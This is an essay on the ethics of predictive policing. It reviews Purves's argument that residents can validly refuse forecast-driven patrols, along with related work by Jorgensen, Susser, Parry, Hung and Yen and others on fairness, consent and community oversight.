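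Jorgensen's conditions rule out most person-based forecasting of street crime. Chicago's heat list, for instance, used people's age and their links to known offenders, and she rejects both as grounds for extra scrutiny. She is more open to predicting fraud and wage theft, because each offence tends to have more victims and the extra scrutiny usually falls on people with the resources to cope with it.

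She sets aside programs that forecast locations. But she says police should not use someone's neighbourhood or zip code to justify extra scrutiny, because people have little real chance of escaping a high-crime area. If an officer stops someone partly for being in a PredPol box, the box works like a zip code, and her objection seems to apply. If the officer only drives past, it is less clear that anyone has been singled out. Her account also doesn't depend on race. An innocent White resident of a heavily patrolled block could have the same complaint as a Black neighbour, whereas Purves's argument compares the burdens on racial groups.

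Susser (2021), in *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, is more concerned with what person-based forecasting assumes about people. He accepts that nearly all judgement involves generalising, so generalising can't be wrong in itself. But it can be wrong if the statistics are false, or if police use a characteristic such as race, which may be unfair to hold against someone even when the correlation is real.

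Susser also objects to using a person's history in this way. Some people were on Chicago's list because they had been victims of crime. He argues that people on such lists can do nothing to avoid the resulting police attention, and that the police no longer presume them innocent. Officers who are sure that the forecast is right treat the person as a machine whose behaviour is already fixed, while officers who know it may be wrong and act anyway sacrifice that person's interests to other people's. Susser suggests giving the forecasts to social workers instead, because they would take a high score as a sign that someone needs help.

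He also leaves place-based forecasting aside, and most of his objections don't apply to a map that makes no prediction about any particular resident. They may apply to how an officer uses the map. Brantingham and colleagues mention the concern that officers could be more likely to act on their biases if they know they are in a forecast area. An officer who stops a man because his block is high-risk has generalised about him, even though the program ranked only the block.

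## Whether residents can refuse policing by forecast

Purves responds to the unequal benefits objection by arguing that people can refuse protection. If their reasons are good enough, he says, the police can't use the benefits to those people to justify burdening other innocent residents.

### Two elevators

Purves takes the idea from the philosopher Jonathan Parry, who imagined a man in an elevator while someone who hates him saws through the cable. A passer-by with a rifle could shoot the attacker, but the man refuses her help because he is deeply committed to non-violence. Parry thinks it would be wrong for her to shoot. Her justification for killing the attacker would be the benefit to the man, and he has ruled that justification out by refusing her help.

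Parry calls this the power of prudential exclusion, a person's power to stop others from citing benefits to that person to justify harming someone else. He compares it to people's power over their bodies and property, which others may not use without consent. Purves adds the example of a patient who declines medical treatment for religious reasons.

In Parry's second case, five people are in the elevator. Four refuse help and the fifth wants it. The passer-by may now shoot, because the fifth person's life is enough to justify killing a would-be murderer. The other four survive too, although they refused help.

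Refusals matter more when a rescue would harm someone innocent. Suppose the shot would also kill a bystander. Saving five people might justify that, but saving one would not, so the rescue is wrong if four of the five refuse it.

### From elevators to patrols

Purves treats policing as the same kind of rescue. An offender threatens several people, and the police can protect them by arresting or deterring the offender. The police can't protect any of these people without protecting all of them, and some want protection while others refuse it. Innocent people whom officers stop or search by mistake are in the bystander's position.

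Purves gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how refusals could change the result. Suppose 1,000 innocent people live in a patrolled area. Each gains 3 units of safety and bears 1 unit of harm, and the benefits must be at least 2.5 times the harm to innocent people.

| Residents who validly refuse | Benefits that count | Burdens | Benefits at least 2.5 times burdens? | Benefits larger than burdens? |
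|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 19% | 2,430 | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 70% | 900 | 1,000 | No | No |

The patrols fail the stricter test once more than a sixth of residents refuse. If the benefits only had to outweigh the burdens, the patrols would not fail until more than two-thirds refused.

A fairly small minority can therefore decide the matter, but only if the required ratio is high and the patrols were already close to failing. Purves says the benefits must greatly outweigh the harm, but not by how much. Parry was discussing the killing of innocent people, and a ratio that suits a death may be too strict for a two-minute stop. But three units of safety for each unit of burden may be generous, given the weak evidence that forecasts prevent more crime than the alternatives.

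### Good enough reasons

A refusal has this effect only if it is valid. If someone turned down a rescue because of the rescuer's race or gender, the benefit to that person would still count. Purves himself raises the objection that citizens of a legitimate state seem to have a duty to go along with effective, democratically authorised ways of reducing crime, so it may be unreasonable for them to refuse. He gives three reasons why Black Americans might still validly refuse.

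The first comes from the philosopher Tommie Shelby, whose first name is given as Thomas in Purves's article. Shelby argues that civic duties depend on reciprocity, so people owe less to a society that denies them a fair share of its benefits. He applies this to Black Americans living in ghetto poverty, so it does not cover every Black resident of a patrolled block. Having a weaker duty to accept patrols is also not in itself a reason to refuse them.

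Distrust of the police is one such reason. Purves reports that as many as 39% of Black Americans know someone the police have physically mistreated, twice the percentage among White Americans. Black people made up about 13% of the US population in 2019 but 25% of those killed by police. The police also enforced slavery and segregation, so Purves thinks Black Americans can reasonably expect harm from a new practice that concentrates patrols near them.

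His third reason is that people have special duties to their families. Among Black Americans, young men are the most likely victims of police violence. A grandmother might therefore refuse patrols that would make her safer but put her grandson at risk.

Like the man in Parry's elevator, she is giving up her own safety to avoid harm to someone else. But she can refuse only her own benefit. If the patrols also make her grandson less likely to be robbed, he would have to refuse that benefit himself. Family duties can also count in favour of patrols, since a mother who fears that a neighbour will shoot her son may feel obliged to ask for more police.

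### What residents have told researchers

These reasons suggest that residents could reasonably refuse, but they don't show how many do. Purves wrote in 2022 that no surveys measured public attitudes to predictive policing, which he found troubling. He relied on indirect evidence, including a 2020 Gallup poll in which 81% of Black Americans wanted the police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did, and 19% wanted them to spend less.

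The poll doesn't help Purves much. He says the burdens will often outweigh the benefits where very few people consent, but 81% is a large majority. That figure includes people who wanted no change, though, and they might object to extra patrols. Gallup also asked about police in general and polled the whole country, so its figures may not apply to the blocks a program selects.

Later research on Black Americans' views has found a similar mixture. Criminal Legal News' *Study Finds Black Americans Want Both Police Presence and Reform* describes a 2024 experiment in which Black respondents overwhelmingly supported keeping or increasing the police presence but also wanted significant reform. In GenForward's *Perspectives on Community Safety from Black America* (2023), more than three-quarters of respondents saw police killings of Black people as a systemic problem, yet a majority would still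 turn to the police for help. GenForward suggests they may do so because they lack concrete alternatives, in which case calling the police is poor evidence that someone welcomes patrols.

Researchers have also begun to ask about predictive policing directly. *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, a 2026 conference paper, used an online survey of 952 people about thirteen police uses of AI. Conservatives were more supportive of all thirteen. Racial and ethnic minority respondents were less supportive of predictive policing, but the difference was not statistically significant after the analysis controlled for politics and other factors. The unadjusted difference is more relevant to Purves, who wants to know how many people refuse, whatever explains it. Even so, people can be unsupportive of a technology without refusing its protection.

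Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, interviewed 60 people in Milwaukee in 2019 after they had tried an interactive crime map. They were 39 residents with no relevant expertise, 14 people with technical backgrounds and seven law enforcement officers. Several residents thought the map could be useful, for instance when choosing where to buy a house. But most were sceptical and worried that police would use such maps to over-police some neighbourhoods or write more tickets. Many mentioned well-known cases of police brutality, which fits Purves's point about distrust.

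The researchers also asked participants to place five patrols on the map. Most residents spread them out so that more neighbourhoods would have some police presence, while the officers put them closer together so that backup would be nearby. This suggests that residents may want patrols spread more evenly, even when they can see where crime is concentrated. The evidence is weak, since 49 of the 60 participants were 30 or younger and the sample was not representative.

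Some residents have organised against forecasting. Freddy Martinez of Lucy Parsons Labs, which investigated Chicago's heat list, told the National Academies workshop that people in high-crime neighbourhoods, whom the programs are meant to protect, are often the ones criticising them. Campaigners can show that some residents refuse and explain why, but a department would need to survey the patrolled blocks to learn how many do.

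### Objections to the argument from refusal

Purves does not take up the following objections in his article. The replies extend what he does say.

A patient can decline surgery without preventing others from having it, but a resident can't opt out of a patrol alone, because officers who deter burglars on a block protect everyone who lives there. So it seems that residents who refuse must either accept protection they don't want or take it away from their neighbours. Purves can reply that the power of prudential exclusion only limits what can justify the patrols, and doesn't give anyone a right to be left alone. Police may still patrol the block if the benefits to everyone else are large enough, just as the passer-by may save all five people in the second elevator.

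In the example above, 810 people go without patrols they wanted because 190 of their neighbours refused. Someone who has been burgled twice might ask why other people's distrust should decide this. The best reply is that nobody is entitled to protection regardless of how much it harms innocent people. If the patrols had done nothing for the 190, they would have failed the same test, and the other 810 would have had no complaint. But the patrols would make the 190 safer, and their neighbours lose protection because that benefit is ignored. The reply is more convincing if the police can protect those neighbours in a less harmful way.

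It is also unclear whose burdens should count. The example counts the burdens on the 810 who accept the patrols. If they also accept their own burdens, only the refusers' 190 units count, and the patrols easily pass. Purves could answer that people who want patrols have not agreed to mistaken searches or arrests. That seems right for serious harms, but less so for the mild discomfort of seeing more police cars.

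A broader worry is that the argument may rule out ordinary hot spots policing. None of Purves's three reasons for refusal depends on an algorithm, so they apply equally if a human analyst chose the block. Purves could accept this and say that concentrated patrols need residents' acceptance however the department chooses the places. A city would then have to change where the patrols go or what officers do there, since cancelling its software would not solve the problem. Residents elsewhere might also refuse patrols, so a department would have to compare the burdens and refusals under each plan.

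Finally, Purves is inconsistent about when benefits count. In his introduction, he counts them only if residents endorse or consent to the policing, but later he counts them unless residents have validly refused it. Suppose 19% of residents refuse, 31% agree and 50% have never heard of the program. Benefits worth 2,430 units count on the later version, but only 930 count on the earlier one, and the patrols then fail even the weaker test.

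The later version fits Parry's cases better, since the man in the elevator actually refuses. But it lets a department benefit from keeping residents uninformed, because people can't refuse a program they don't know about. A department could avoid this by telling residents where it plans to send patrols and what officers will do, then asking for objections. It would also have to ask for reasons, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a refusal is valid.

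Hunt, a philosopher and former FBI agent, argues in *The Limits of Reallocative and Algorithmic Policing* (2022) that algorithmic policing is justified only if police prioritize respect for personhood, through community policing and other strategies that promote dignity. This condition does not require anyone to count refusals and would protect people who never get a chance to object, although a department would still have to work out what respect requires.

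### What Purves recommends

Purves concludes that "Police attention directed at a community must be welcome to be fair." He tentatively suggests ways to make it more welcome, including community-led policing, in which residents help set priorities and choose strategies. He cites research suggesting that people view the police more favourably when officers concentrate on serious crimes. Informal conversations with officers are also associated with better opinions of the police, and stops and arrests with worse ones.

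Charlotte Gill, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the National Academies workshop that most of the "community-oriented" programs she and her colleagues reviewed involved the community only passively or indirectly. For example, officers might go door to door asking about safety but give residents no part in deciding what to do. Gill recommended involving residents before a department buys forecasting software.

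Residents also need to understand what they are accepting, and Purves thinks the opacity of the algorithms makes this harder. Companies may keep the code secret, most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to interpret some machine-learning systems. PredPol's basic formula is fairly simple, but ResourceRouter, which Purves later helped to debias, has about 150 inputs. If officers can't explain a forecast, residents may suspect that it hides discrimination or lets the police avoid responsibility.

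Officers may not know how the forecasts are made either. One told Haque and colleagues that no one had explained the algorithm behind the predictions his team received, and that the predictions sometimes conflicted with what officers knew of the neighbourhood. Several residents, by contrast, said that using the map and seeing how police might allocate resources helped them develop trust.

Purves thinks human analysts aren't always more transparent than a program, because their biases can be harder to examine than its inputs. But residents can at least ask an analyst to justify a decision.

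His other suggestion is problem-oriented policing, in which police look for the causes of crime at a particular place and test ways to remove them. This need not involve more patrols. Purves argues that if such measures deter crime about as well as extra patrols, police should prefer them because they do less harm to innocent people. These measures are also easier to justify where many residents refuse patrols.

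A project led by Rutgers University used risk terrain modelling to map gun violence in Newark, New Jersey, and found it concentrated around bodegas, or small corner shops. Residents interviewed the owners and customers, and after several discussions the project installed lighting. Nancy La Vigne told the National Academies workshop that certain violent crimes then fell. Her account included no comparison area, so the lighting may not have caused the fall. But the project shows that a forecast can be useful without sending more officers to the neighbourhood.

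### From refusal to public trust

In 2023 Purves developed his suggestions into advice for software developers, police departments and community advocates. Purves and Jenkins (2023), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, assume that police will keep using such software and set out conditions for using it legitimately. Policing must respect constitutional rights, be competent and proportionate, enforce the law equally, and promote public trust. Their recommendations include the following:

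- Ask residents about their priorities first, and choose technology to serve those priorities.
- Create citizen-led advisory committees with real powers of oversight.
- Measure how the software affects trust in the police and approval of their actions, and change its design or use if approval falls.
- Consider other methods of crime analysis if the department can't use the software without irreparably damaging public trust.

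Public trust now has much of the role that refusal had in the 2022 argument, and it is easier to measure. But a city's average trust could stay high even if most people on a few heavily patrolled blocks objected. The last recommendation is also weaker than the earlier argument seems to require. If a department replaced the software with an analyst who chose the same blocks, residents would have the same reasons to refuse.

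Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that the strongest sceptics may not want to join an advisory committee. They see no obvious solution except gradually repairing relations with the police. Until then, a committee's approval may be poor evidence of what the people most likely to refuse think.

They also want departments to test whether the software works, ideally in randomised trials. Yet they describe such a trial as an experiment on a community and think it would not meet the ethical standards for research. Researchers have run trials anyway, but the need for them still poses a problem for Purves's argument. Residents need evidence of the benefits to make an informed choice, and police may have to patrol their streets to collect that evidence.

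In *Technological Disruption and the Backfire Objection to Predictive Policing*, Jenkins argues that even accurate, unbiased forecasting may be wrong if it erodes trust and people stop cooperating with the police. A department would have to take this practical concern seriously even if it rejected Parry's view of refusal. Jenkins's argument requires evidence that forecasting reduces trust, whereas Purves's could apply even if everyone kept cooperating.

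### Why equal participation may not be enough

Hung and Yen (2023), in *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness*, doubt that giving everyone an equal say would make the process fair. If some groups have more power, equal participation may reproduce or amplify the imbalance. The people making decisions may also lack the concepts to understand what disadvantaged residents tell them about discrimination. Hung and Yen therefore propose more seats for local young people and for organisations such as Data for Black Lives, and more resources to help underrepresented groups take part.

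Hung and Yen raise a similar doubt about Andrew Ferguson's proposal that police should need approval from technology experts and juries of affected residents before using such tools. A jury can represent a neighbourhood well only if the residents share expectations about public safety and trust one another enough to act together. Such trust and shared expectations tend to be weaker in neighbourhoods with more violence. Hung and Yen want governments to invest in local organisations, such as youth centres and tenants' associations, so that residents are better able to exercise control.

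Adding seats to a committee would not settle whether the new members can speak for everyone on a block. In Parry's account, each person decides whether to exclude their own benefit, so a representative's approval can't cancel a neighbour's refusal. The committee could still find out who objects and why, and press the department to change its plans.

Hung and Yen also want cities to respond to forecasts with job training, education and health services, as part of a wider social safety net, instead of relying on arrests or warnings. Such help would burden innocent neighbours less than patrols do, and each resident could decline it, provided the police did not treat a refusal as a reason for suspicion.
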